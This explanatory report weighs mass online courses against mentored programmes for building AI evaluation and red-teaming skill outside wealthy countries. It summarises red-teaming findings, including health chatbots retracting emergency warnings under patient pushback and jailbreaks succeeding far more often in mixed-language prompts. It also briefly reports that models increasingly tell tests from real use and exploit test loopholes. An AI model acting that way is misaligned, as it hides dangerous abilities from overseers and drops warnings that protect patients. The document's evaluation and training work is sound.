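# Can mass online training build AI evaluation and safety expertise outside wealthy countries?

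## What AI evaluation work involves and who does it now

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what risks it poses. Developers use the results when they decide whether to release a product, governments when they write rules, and hospitals or banks when they choose what to buy. Few people do this work for a living, and most of them live in a handful of rich countries, although the systems are used nearly everywhere.

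People who want more AI evaluators outside wealthy countries disagree about how to get them. Some would teach thousands at a time through online courses. Some think people learn evaluation almost only in small groups with a mentor. Others would start with institutions, such as national testing bodies, where evaluators can find work and keep learning. Judging between these approaches requires a fairly exact idea of what evaluators do day to day.

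### One chatbot, checked three ways

Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit that works on maternal care in Kenya, answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message. It receives more than 15,000 questions a day, according to its entry at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that backs social ventures. Many of the replies come from a large language model, which is software that has learned to write from huge amounts of text. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) helped pay for the 2024 version, UlizaLlama, and describes it as the world's first such model for health in Kiswahili. If a mother is unhappy with an answer, a person takes over. Jacaranda estimated at the time that the model still made errors in 30% of cases.

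An evaluation would break down that 30%, because a wrong answer about bananas and a missed haemorrhage both count as errors, but only the missed haemorrhage can kill. An evaluator might collect several hundred real questions, ask clinicians to mark the replies, and report how often the chatbot missed a danger sign and in which kinds of message.

Part of evaluation work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its weaknesses. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) red-teamed three WhatsApp health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, using a second AI model to play the patient for up to ten turns. The chatbots' first replies correctly identified emergencies, but they backed off from their warnings when the simulated patient played down the symptoms without giving any new medical information. One agreed that a baby moving less at 32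 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" because the patient thought babies sleep a lot.

An AI audit is a structured check of a system or its maker against a stated standard, ending in a report that others can rely on. An auditor of the Kiswahili chatbot would read its replies, but would also ask whose messages trained it, who can see those messages now, and whether anyone responds when it flags an emergency. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count a check as an audit only if it is independent, concerns a specific system in or near use, and produces documented findings. They exclude thirteen lighter reviews that their own organisation, Eticas, carried out in Africa and Asia, including two of Kenyan chatbots for weather advice and government services.

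Anyone whose work is evaluation, red-teaming or audit counts here as an evaluator.

### The ladder of six tasks

The work divides into six tasks, listed here roughly in order of how much engineering and privileged access each one demands.

| Task | Skills | Tools | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Probing a model with prompts in one's own language | Fluency, local knowledge, careful notes | A phone or a browser | The public chat window |
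| 2. Labelling outputs against a guide | Fluency, consistent judgement, some subject knowledge | A spreadsheet and a written guide | None beyond the saved answers |
| 3. Running an existing test suite | Basic programming, statistics, reading logs | Testing software, a modest computing budget | A programming interface, or a model that anyone can download |
| 4. Designing a new test | Subject expertise, sampling, writing marking schemes | Real user questions, expert markers | As for task 3, often with usage data |
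| 5. Testing agents or dangerous capabilities | Software engineering, plus security or biology expertise | Sealed test environments | Deep, sometimes to unreleased models or to versions with weaker safeguards |
| 6. Writing an audit that others can rely on | Statistics, interviewing, data protection, clear reporting | Records, documents, a stated standard | The operator's data and staff |

Probing a model takes few resources and still finds problems. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), testers asked a model from the French company Mistral to help find a buyer for stolen goods. The model was cautious in English, but it failed to understand the same request in literal Swahili and only partly understood a more natural wording. A Llama model, from Meta, handled a request about a fake bank account cautiously in English and in both kinds of Swahili, so the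 weakness depends on the model as well as the language.

Labelling is harder than it sounds. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages in which people judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the hair sample would need before mentioning the law and suggesting a legal professional. An AI marker passed the answer because it contained a warning, but the human marker failed it because the detail amounted to help. Four Korean reviewers disagreed on several answers, and one reviewer's verdict sometimes changed on a second reading. A good guide and some practice reduce such disagreement. In *Script Gap*, a study in India by Khullar, Desai and colleagues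 (2025), a second person independently labelled 200 health messages, and the two sets of labels matched 87.5% of the time.

Software could do part of the labelling. In the ten-language test, the AI marker differed from the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six languages, including Japanese, where it differed on 18.9%. Kiswahili was not among the six, but the Kenyan reviewers still caught the marker recording "no refusal" for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

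Evaluators start to need programming when they run an existing test suite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government testing bodies, expects new outside evaluators to start at about this stage. In the steps it sets out, evaluators first write down the claim the test should support, then survey the available benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Two programs, Inspect and Moonshot, include many benchmarks. Evaluators next check whether the benchmark is too easy to separate strong models and whether a model may have seen the answers in training. They then choose the prompt format, settings and scoring method, run the test, and do a good deal of debugging.

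Beginners struggle with one step in the guide, capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A clumsy prompt makes a capable model look weak, and a test that understates dangerous abilities is worse than no test. When software marks the answers, the guide also recommends that a person check a sample of the marks.

Designing a new test takes less coding and more thought about what the test measures. A translated question may no longer test what it was meant to. Canadian reviewers in the ten-language test noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer tests respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Researchers in Africa already design tests well. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, drew 507 cases at random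 from 5,107 Kenyan clinical scenarios and gave them to five models and to Kenyan clinicians. Physicians rated the answers on eleven scales without knowing their source. In Rwanda, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers. Both teams had co-authors from the University of Birmingham and from PATH, a global health organisation, so the work reflects partnership as much as local capacity.

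The fifth task is testing AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, which need similar resources. An AI agent is a model that can act, for example by running code or using a bank's software, and testing one means building a sealed copy of the environment where it would act. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes a Kiswahili section, written by Kenya's institute, in which models faced tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. The testers checked whether the model refused and whether it used its tools correctly. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, and they need experts in those fields. These tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from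 real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

An audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, shows what audits can add. Eticas did the audit for the Inter-American Development Bank and published the result in 2021. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the team interviewed developers and clinical staff, examined how the system handled personal data, and analysed 2,874 hospital records. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's positive predictions were right for 67.9% of the men and 39.3% of the women. It also missed real cases disproportionately often among the younger women. The auditors recommended that hospitals warn their staff about this.

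Another Eticas audit examined a Latin American government's system for scoring children's risk of harm. The system scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking, but its detection rate was 73% at the level that triggered an alert. The report went to the ministry in March 2020 and was not released, so outsiders could not check whether anything changed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose enough for readers to understand and trust a result, but makes an exception for details that would help an attacker.

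Few people need to reach all six levels. A nurse who labels answers well may be more useful in designing a health test for AI than a programmer who has run fifty benchmarks, as long as a colleague handles the code.

### Who does the work, and where

AI companies do much of the testing before release. They have the fullest access to their own models but also a stake in the results. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage its models' risks. Most such efforts are still voluntary. Also in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

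Governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced AI systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's institute, AISI, lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Kenya, the only African member. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a notice from the US standards agency, NIST, gives the same ten and describes them all as government bodies.

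Kenya is the only one that is not wealthy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also count Singapore as part of the Global South, but its income per head is among the highest in the world. India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia are absent. The institutes are small, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that they average a few dozen staff and about 10 million dollars a year. They concentrate on the most advanced models, so a welfare office's scoring software, for example, is outside their remit.

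Africa may get more of its own AI safety and standards bodies. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) quotes Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, on talks that gained momentum after the Kenyan and French presidents met. Eswatini has launched a standards centre that aims, among other things, to reduce dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

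Independent testers are the largest group by headcount and possibly the most unevenly spread across countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, 84 of them specialists, with more than 12,500 employees between them. Over ten years, they found fewer than twenty published audits or lighter assessments of systems in use in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, has an interest in this finding because it carries out audits and argues that funders should require them. The count also leaves out unpublished work, including two of Eticas's own audits, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even with a fair amount of undercounting.

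Latin American universities also do some of this work. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method to reconstruct a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and found flaws in its training data. A group at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez has reviewed more than a dozen public-sector systems. But the research, like the industry, leans toward the West. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a review of online platform audits in which 84% of the studies used Western samples.

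### Why it matters who does the testing

In India, Khullar and colleagues worked with a nonprofit that answers WhatsApp questions about pregnancy and newborn babies. In their data, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were written in the Latin alphabet. Standard tests for Indian languages mostly use the native scripts, so they don't reflect how most of these messages were written.

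In one study, people sorted 3,153 real messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages too vague to judge, and several leading models did the same. When messages were in Latin letters instead of native script, the better models' scores fell by 1 to 8 points on average. The drop reached 24 points for some pairings of model and language, and was worst for Nepali. The models' most common error was calling a clear message too vague. On non-emergencies, that error rose from 12.8% in native script to 25.2% in Latin letters. The models recognised emergencies almost as often in Latin letters (65.4%) as in native script (66.8%).

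The researchers project nearly 2 million extra sorting errors at this one organisation if a model did all its triage. This figure is an extrapolation, not a count of observed errors. The case is instructive because the remedy was easy once somebody had noticed the problem. Converting the messages into native script before triage recovered most of the loss.

Wider evidence mostly points the same way. In the ten-language test, answers in other languages were usually a little less safe than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the safeguards. Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean each fell to around 50% acceptable answers on at least one model. But English did worse than other languages on privacy, and French showed almost no gap overall. The test covered two older models, with a single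 run per language and few reviewers, so it is better evidence that gaps exist than of how large they are today.

Harmful requests seem to succeed more often in mixed language than in translation. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, report that such requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and about 69% when the writer blended languages within a sentence, as many people in India do every day. These figures come from different models and prompts than the ten-language test, so the results cannot be compared directly. Still, they suggest that translating an English test, as an outsider would naturally do, misses a good part of the problem. They also report that a factual correction made to a model in English often fails to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

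Better models may not make this work obsolete. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 real health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of them high-risk, depending on the country. The rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 reversed the rise in only two of the four countries. The judge also changed its rating to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe when it was given what the same user had disclosed earlier, such as an ulcer or past surgery. The donors were paid crowdworkers, no doctor marked the answers, and there was no comparison group from a rich country, so the study cannot show that these users fare worse than Americans. It does show harms that invented test cases would probably miss.

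Putting much effort into local evaluators seems worthwhile, despite two reasonable objections. The first is that fewer people are exposed to AI where few use it, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But a service such as Jacaranda's reaches women who may never have opened a chatbot themselves, and many of them have no doctor nearby to correct a bad answer. The second is that outsiders can now simulate local users with AI, as Mittal and colleagues did. But their simulated patients became realistic only after the people who run the chatbots had compared them with real conversations over several rounds. The pushback and local constraints also had to be spelled out, because simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default. Both the Indian and the Kenyan work needed someone who knew how the users write and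 what they leave out, and such people were scarce. They usually live in the country, though they don't have to.

### Training formats, and what counts as a skill that lasts

Six formats for training such people recur in the debate:

- A massive open online course (MOOC) is open to anyone, who usually takes it alone, with recorded lessons and automatic marking.
- A cohort-based course is an online course for small groups that meet on a schedule with a facilitator.
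- A bootcamp is a short, intensive, project-based course, usually selective, with 20 to 30 students in a class.
- A fellowship is a funded period of research or practice under a named mentor.
- An apprenticeship means learning a job by doing it, for pay, under an experienced practitioner.
- Institutional twinning is a partnership over several years in which an established institution helps a newer one to do the same work.

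Durable skill means being able to do the task a year after training with the ordinary tools of the job, but without a tutor or worked solution. A certificate earned in the last week of a course is not evidence of this. The standard depends on the level of work. A labeller would need to mark a new batch of Kiswahili answers and agree with experienced markers about as often as those markers agree with one another. Someone running a test suite would need to get an unfamiliar benchmark working and notice when a bug has made the score wrong.

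## The case for mass online courses

Supporters of mass online courses point first to scale. Most countries have hardly any evaluators, and a programme that trains thirty people a year would need decades to train enough for Nigeria or Indonesia. A recorded lesson costs about the same to make whether a hundred people watch it or a hundred thousand. Learners need no visa, plane ticket or leave from work, so a nurse in Kisumu could study in the evenings and keep seeing patients.

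Advocates also argue that talented people live everywhere, but opportunities to use their talent are concentrated in a few cities. Someone in Dhaka with patience and good judgement may never hear of a fellowship in London, and may lack the degrees and referees its selectors look for. An open course lets that person show what they can do in a few evenings. If one learner in two hundred would make a good evaluator, thirty people picked at random would probably include none, while 20,000 would include about a hundred. Selective programmes don't pick at random, so this argument is strongest where selectors are bad at predicting who will do well.

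### How BlueDot Impact teaches thousands

The nonprofit BlueDot Impact has made the largest attempt to act on this view in AI safety, the effort to keep AI from causing serious harm. According to its *About us* page, it grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and now has a staff of 20, most of them in San Francisco and London. In 2025, after interviewing more than 50 specialists, it argued that AI safety needs a whole workforce, including capability evaluators, compliance auditors, red-teamers, treaty negotiators and biosecurity experts.

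BlueDot Impact's courses are free, but unlike MOOCs, they require an application, and BlueDot puts those it accepts into groups of about eight that meet on Zoom. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* describes a course with six sessions, held over six weeks or six days. For each session, participants read and write for two or three hours, then discuss the material for two hours with a facilitator who works in the field. The course takes about 30 hours in all and covers evaluations and red-teaming along with several other subjects, including how to train models to behave as intended and how to interpret their inner workings. Participants would learn what evaluators do but get little practice doing it.

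BlueDot offers the practice separately. It says its Project Sprint gives people who can already code another 30 hours to make their own contribution to safety research or engineering, with weekly mentoring from an expert. BlueDot also presents the technical course as preparation for competitive fellowships and bootcamps. So the organisation that teaches at the largest scale still treats its courses as a first step before more closely supervised training.

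About 400 people took the first course in 2022. BlueDot Impact trained 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and the total passed 10,000 in 2026. The newest figure is 12,000, from BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* page for the entry-level course. These figures include people who took a course but did not finish it.

BlueDot's growth depended on automating the paperwork and finding more facilitators. In 2022, two staff members spent two weeks reading 450 applications, and one spent another three months running the logistics. Two years later, the logistics took about a fifth of one person's time. Finding facilitators was harder. BlueDot struggled to recruit enough in 2022 and had to limit its places for some time afterwards. It then began hiring "teaching fellows" who lead five to ten groups each.

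BlueDot Impact's *Tech Lead*, a job advert from September 2025, set a goal of training about 100,000 people a year by 2027 through The Future of AI, a two-hour introduction that people take alone. This is the closest thing BlueDot has to a MOOC. Teaching 100,000 people in groups of eight would take 12,500 groups, and 1,250 facilitators even if each led ten groups, which helps to explain why the target is for a course people take alone. In the same advert, BlueDot hoped to place more than 4,000 people in AI safety work, which is probably a better guide to how many specialists it expects to produce.

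Online courses can also grow through groups run by other people. BlueDot Impact lets anyone copy and adapt its materials without asking, provided they credit it and run the course under their own name. It also asks organisers to report standout participants so that it can connect them with opportunities. In *Who we are*, written around the start of 2024, BlueDot Impact's staff estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide used its curricula. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) offered local groups a similar arrangement with a different curriculum. Its central organisers handle applications and scheduling and train the facilitators, while each local group recruits its members, who meet in groups of five to ten.

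This model suits poorer countries better than a course run from London, because the facilitator can share the learners' time zone and explain things in their language. In 2025, AI Safety South Africa ran twelve-week courses on governance and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), online and in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg and Pretoria. Translation is harder because BlueDot doesn't own many of the readings it links to, and a group that wants them in Kiswahili or Hindi may have to ask each owner for permission.

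### Whom an open door lets in

BlueDot has published evidence on whether selectors can spot talent in advance. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared BlueDot's ratings of applicants with their performance on the course. Among those with the top rating, 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of everyone else. Their attendance was no better either. A spot check of rejected applicants found several who seemed to have deserved a place.

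All this favours the advocates, because if reading applications carefully does little to predict who will do good work, it makes sense to admit more people and watch what they do. But the comparison covers only people BlueDot had already accepted, so it can't show that selection is useless. Top-rated applicants were also about twice as likely as others to earn a facilitator's recommendation (11% against 5%).

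The figures on countries are less encouraging. Jones counted participants as strong if they had the top application rating, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with income per head above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. So up to a fifth of the class came from poorer countries, probably more than many residential programmes could manage, but few of them counted as strong.

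Jones suggested that people in richer countries may have more practice in writing and argument, more time and money to spend on a project, and better internet connections. BlueDot had already tried small grants for project costs and better audio equipment. Jones decided against considering country in admissions, partly because it would be unfair. All three of his explanations describe disadvantages that free admission leaves in place, and none implies that talent is scarcer in poor countries.

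Most participants also came through people already close to the field. About 60% of those accepted came on a recommendation. Roughly 20% heard of the course through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and 15% through 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in that movement. BlueDot accepted 14% of the applicants who came through its paid LinkedIn advertisements. A third of those accepted dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants, and none became a strong participant. The numbers were small, and early results from the next round of advertising looked about ten times more cost-effective. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the calculation with one learner in two hundred, because the share of promising people may fall as a course reaches people who weren't already looking for it.

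Getting onto a course may not be enough for learners far from the usual centres. A Nigerian microbiologist who completed AGI Strategy valued its push to turn ideas into projects, and left with a plan to watch for disease outbreaks by sampling in unmonitored rural areas. But the strategies discussed often assumed strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which much of the world lacks. The microbiologist found nobody in biosecurity interested in the plan, and felt that the community favoured certain kinds of people and places.

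### What became of the 2022 class

BlueDot's most detailed evidence about careers covers the 342 people it offered places on its 2022 alignment course. Staff judged from the applications that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, staff checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and other traces online, and sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 of the 342 (36%) were now working on AI safety roughly full-time.

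Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot's staff thought the course had helped them get there sooner or do better once there. The other 20 had been planning a different career or had no plan. After comparing their original plans with what they did next and with their survey answers, the staff believed that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. They would make up at most 6% of the people offered places.

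Even this smaller claim goes beyond the evidence. Applicants were already interested in the subject, and BlueDot picked those it thought most promising. The field was also growing fast. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Britain set up its AI safety institute a year later, so there were jobs in 2024 that had not existed when the course began. Some of the 20 would surely have noticed them without the course. The survey, done for the people who ran the course, also asked former participants about a free course they had chosen to take.

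BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants it turned down that year as a comparison group by tracing them in the same way, although they would have differed from those it accepted. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would have given a better comparison. Without one, the inference about the 20 is plausible for some of them, but nobody can tell how many. The count also covers every kind of AI safety work in any country, so it doesn't show how many people became evaluators outside wealthy countries.

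Later claims have the same weakness. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but this is hard to compare with the 36% because it is a share of only those who finish. The total also depends on the definition. BlueDot's 2025 job advert said about 1,000 of its 5,000 trainees were in "high-impact jobs", but its technical course page, written after the number trained had doubled, mentions only hundreds working to make AI go well.

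### Programmes that aim at millions

Governments and companies aim to train many more people. Nigeria's government launched its 3 Million Technical Talent programme in 2023 and aims to train three million people by 2027 in subjects that include data analysis, software testing and machine learning. In 2025, India's government opened YUVA AI for All, a free course of about four and a half hours, and hopes to reach ten million people with it. Microsoft promised in January 2025 to train ten million people in India in AI skills by 2030. UN bodies tend to work through partners or focus on one profession. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, gathers courses from many providers in its AI Skills Coalition. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has a free online course on AI and the rule of law for judges and court staff.

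Hardly any of this training teaches evaluation. A course that does should have learners practise at least one of the six tasks in the ladder, from probing a model in their own language to writing an audit. India's short course introduces AI and its responsible use, and most company training teaches people to use a product for work. UNESCO's course can help judges ask better questions about software, but it does not teach them to test it.

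The same is true of courses with a more critical purpose. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Education* lists a free self-paced introduction to responsible AI and courses on human rights, policy and economics in Africa, two of them with South African universities. These would suit a civil servant who has to write rules for AI or buy a system, but would not prepare them to measure how often a chatbot misses a danger sign.

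Nigeria's software-testing track comes closest to teaching AI evaluation. Software testers already write test cases, run them and record what fails, which is much of the work of running a test suite on a model. The main difference is that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so passing a test once proves little. Supporters of mass teaching could reasonably propose adding a unit on AI evaluation to such a track, since the government has already paid to recruit people. Courses in AI use could include a lighter version, in which learners look for bad answers in their own language and record them carefully. That would reach far more people than BlueDot does, but would teach them only the basics.

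### What has to be true for this to work

Mass online courses can build expertise only if enough people finish them. On the alignment course that began in June 2024, BlueDot Impact found that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% on the previous course. These figures look fairly good, but they come from small groups with a facilitator. MOOCs generally lose far more of their learners, so a course that people take alone is unlikely to match these rates.

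Those who finish also have to learn the harder tasks. BlueDot staff rated 56% of the projects from the June course as high-quality, or about 28% of participants. They set a demanding standard, requiring work that was new, clearly written, useful to others and relevant to AI safety. But a project could meet it without testing any system, and staff rated the projects too early to tell whether the skills would last. Probing and labelling should be the easiest tasks to teach at scale. Designing a test or auditing a hospital's software takes judgement, which people usually acquire by having someone experienced correct their work. A facilitator who meets eight people for two hours a week can give only a little of that correction.

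Finally, people have to use the skill where evaluators are scarce. The employers that BlueDot lists for its alumni include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI institute, the European Commission and RAND, an American research organisation. Apart from the United Nations, nearly all the listed employers are based in North America or Europe. A graduate in Lagos can take the course without a visa but may need one to do this work for a living, and would then no longer be working as an evaluator in Nigeria.

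## The case for small programmes with mentors

People who favour small programmes see evaluation as a craft, and think learners need much more correction than a large online course can give. Suppose a learner tests whether a model can find security holes in a website, and the model scores 30%. The model may be weak at the task, but it's also possible that the prompt was clumsy, the marking software rejected good answers, or the model ran out of steps just before it finished. A recorded lesson can list these possibilities, but an experienced evaluator can read a few runs in the logs with the learner and point to the explanation that fits. After enough of these sessions, the learner checks the logs without being reminded.

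The other half of the argument is that these programmes provide structure. Good exercises are already free online, so on this view a programme justifies its cost by getting people to do them. It gives participants a timetable, a partner who expects them to turn up, and someone who answers when they get stuck.

The view has supporters in Africa as well as in London. Deep Learning Indaba (2026), which runs a large mentoring programme and a yearly gathering for African machine-learning researchers, calls mentorship "a central driver of long-term impact" on careers and confidence.

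### Five weeks in London

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, has published an unusually detailed account of one such programme. Its eighth round ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Most days began with a lecture, after which participants wrote code in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. The first week, on the basics of neural networks, was optional. The next three covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and evaluation in turn, and the final week was for projects.

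ARENA received 571 applications and selected participants using a coding test and interviews. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. In the evaluation week they worked out which harms to test for, used a model to write test questions, learned the testing program Inspect and built agents. On average they rated their evaluation skill at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. Their confidence in designing a test rose from 5.0 to 8.1.

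Nobody checked these ratings against participants' actual work. At the end, ARENA asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate, and most thought so, though a fair number said they had underestimated themselves. This gives a little more reason to trust the first ratings but not the second, because people who have just learned a subject's vocabulary may rate themselves a 7 and still miss a broken marking script. ARENA also collected the second ratings on the last day, so they cannot show whether the skill lasted a year.

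Participants in the five-week course estimated that the material from its four taught weeks would have taken them a total of 9.6 weeks to learn on their own, not counting the projects. The time saved varied greatly by subject. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 for evaluation, the lowest figure on the course, so the evaluation week saved them about a day and a half. Only one of the 26 participants chose evaluation as their favourite part.

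This is a problem for the craft argument, because participants thought they could learn evaluation alone more easily than anything else ARENA teaches. Their complaints about the week suggest why. Some found its exercises gave less immediate feedback than earlier ones, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. So ARENA seems to have taught the tools, which people can learn from a manual, more than the judgement that mentors are supposed to pass on. The 1.3-week figure probably reflects that week's exercises more than evaluation as a whole.

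The argument about structure is better supported. One participant said the main benefit was not speed, and that ARENA had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone.

ARENA reports that six of its 26 participants had full-time positions in AI safety when the course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, and ARENA credits two of those processes to the five-week London course. Eight more were applying for jobs.

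Participants rated the office highest, at 9.4 out of 10. It was at the London Initiative for Safe AI, where several safety organisations and fellowships work side by side. Many said they learned most about the field over shared lunches. The cohort came from Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, and those from India and Argentina lost access to the office and the people there when they went home.

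The International Programme on AI Evaluation fits the subject more closely. The 150-hour course is mostly online, with a week in Valencia, and takes 40 people from around the world. It covers measurement, red-teaming, safety and policy, and leads to a diploma from ValgrAI, a Valencian research foundation. The organisers pay for tuition, travel and accommodation and help with visa applications, but participants pay the visa fee. Someone with a job in Nairobi could manage one week abroad much more easily than five weeks.

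### Saturdays in the learner's own city

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) lets learners train in person without leaving their own city. It teaches ARENA's exercises, with ARENA's permission, on 14 Saturdays from 9.30 to 5. Learners code in pairs, while a teaching assistant helps them online. The programme suits people who already program well but cannot leave a job or a family.

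The first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. TARA picked 21 of 46 applicants from their written applications, without interviews. Nineteen finished, which meant attending at least ten sessions and completing a project. Each finisher had paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back. Covering all of ARENA's material at this pace would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA dropped reinforcement learning but kept three Saturdays for evaluation. Some projects were real evaluation work, such as adding benchmarks to Inspect's public collection.

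Of the learners TARA selected, 90% completed the programme, well above the 50% who finished a project on BlueDot's June 2024 course. The two groups differ, though, because TARA's learners could already code and had put money down.

Afterwards, the 19 finishers estimated their chances of getting through ARENA's curriculum alone. The average was 41.8%, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. If these estimates are right, about eight of the 19 would have managed without TARA. But they are guesses by people who had just enjoyed a course, and some may have been thinking of all of ARENA, which is more work than the part TARA teaches. Even so, the gap between 42% and 90% is wide enough that some of it would remain even if the guesses were considerably biased in TARA's favour.

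The career results are promising but come from few graduates. TARA (2026) found that 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. It lost track of the other four finishers, who are probably less likely to be in the field. If none of them secured either, the share falls to 9 of 19, or 47%. Part of the result also reflects graduates moving from one programme to another. After six months, 29% were in AI safety roles and another 29% were on further fellowships such as SPAR, which pairs part-time learners with research mentors.

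None of this happened in a poorer country, but TARA included Manila when it planned classes in seven cities for its first round of 2026. Taipei later dropped off the list. Shortly before the classes began in March, Kyriacos, TARA's founder, reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* that it had accepted about 75 people across the other six: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Tokyo and Manila. Manila is the only one of the six outside a wealthy country. The results TARA advertised in July had shifted slightly since January, which suggests that they now include the 2026 classes, but they combine all the cities, so a reader cannot tell whether people in Manila finished as often as people in Melbourne.

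TARA listed twelve cities for its second round of 2026, including Manila again and, for the first time, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad. It said it would choose between them based on the number and strength of applicants. In August, TARA's *One week left* (2026) was still advertising for teachers. The work was about 13 hours a week at 80 Australian dollars an hour, and teachers could work in Indian hours. After what happened with Taipei, the three Indian cities are best counted as plans until TARA reports a class in one of them.

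In the first round of 2026, each assistant was to guide about 26 people in two cities. At that ratio, TARA would need about twenty assistants teaching two rounds each to reach its goal of training more than 1,000 people a year. That looks achievable, partly because an assistant can live anywhere. But assistants must have completed most of ARENA's curriculum, so the supply depends on earlier graduates coming back to teach. At least one graduate of the 2025 round now helps manage the programme.

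TARA's organisers reported that pairing people of very different skill held some of them back, and thought they had done too little to connect graduates with jobs and researchers. Graduates in Sydney can make up for that more easily than graduates in Manila, where fewer organisations work on AI safety. The first round cost about 900 Australian dollars per person, but TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* notes that the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants.

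### Programmes in South Africa and the Philippines

South Africa has hosted more mentored AI safety training than most countries outside the wealthy group. The lightest of these programmes is ML4Good, which runs free eight-day residential camps for about 20 people. It scheduled two for South Africa from 17 to 25 April 2026, one technical and one on governance. Participants do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and pay for their own travel unless they need help. The camps are meant for people from the surrounding region, according to ML4Good's *Autumn '26 Re-application* (2026). ML4Good advertises that its alumni have gone on to Britain's AI institute, the European Commission and the MATS research fellowship, but it does not say how many.

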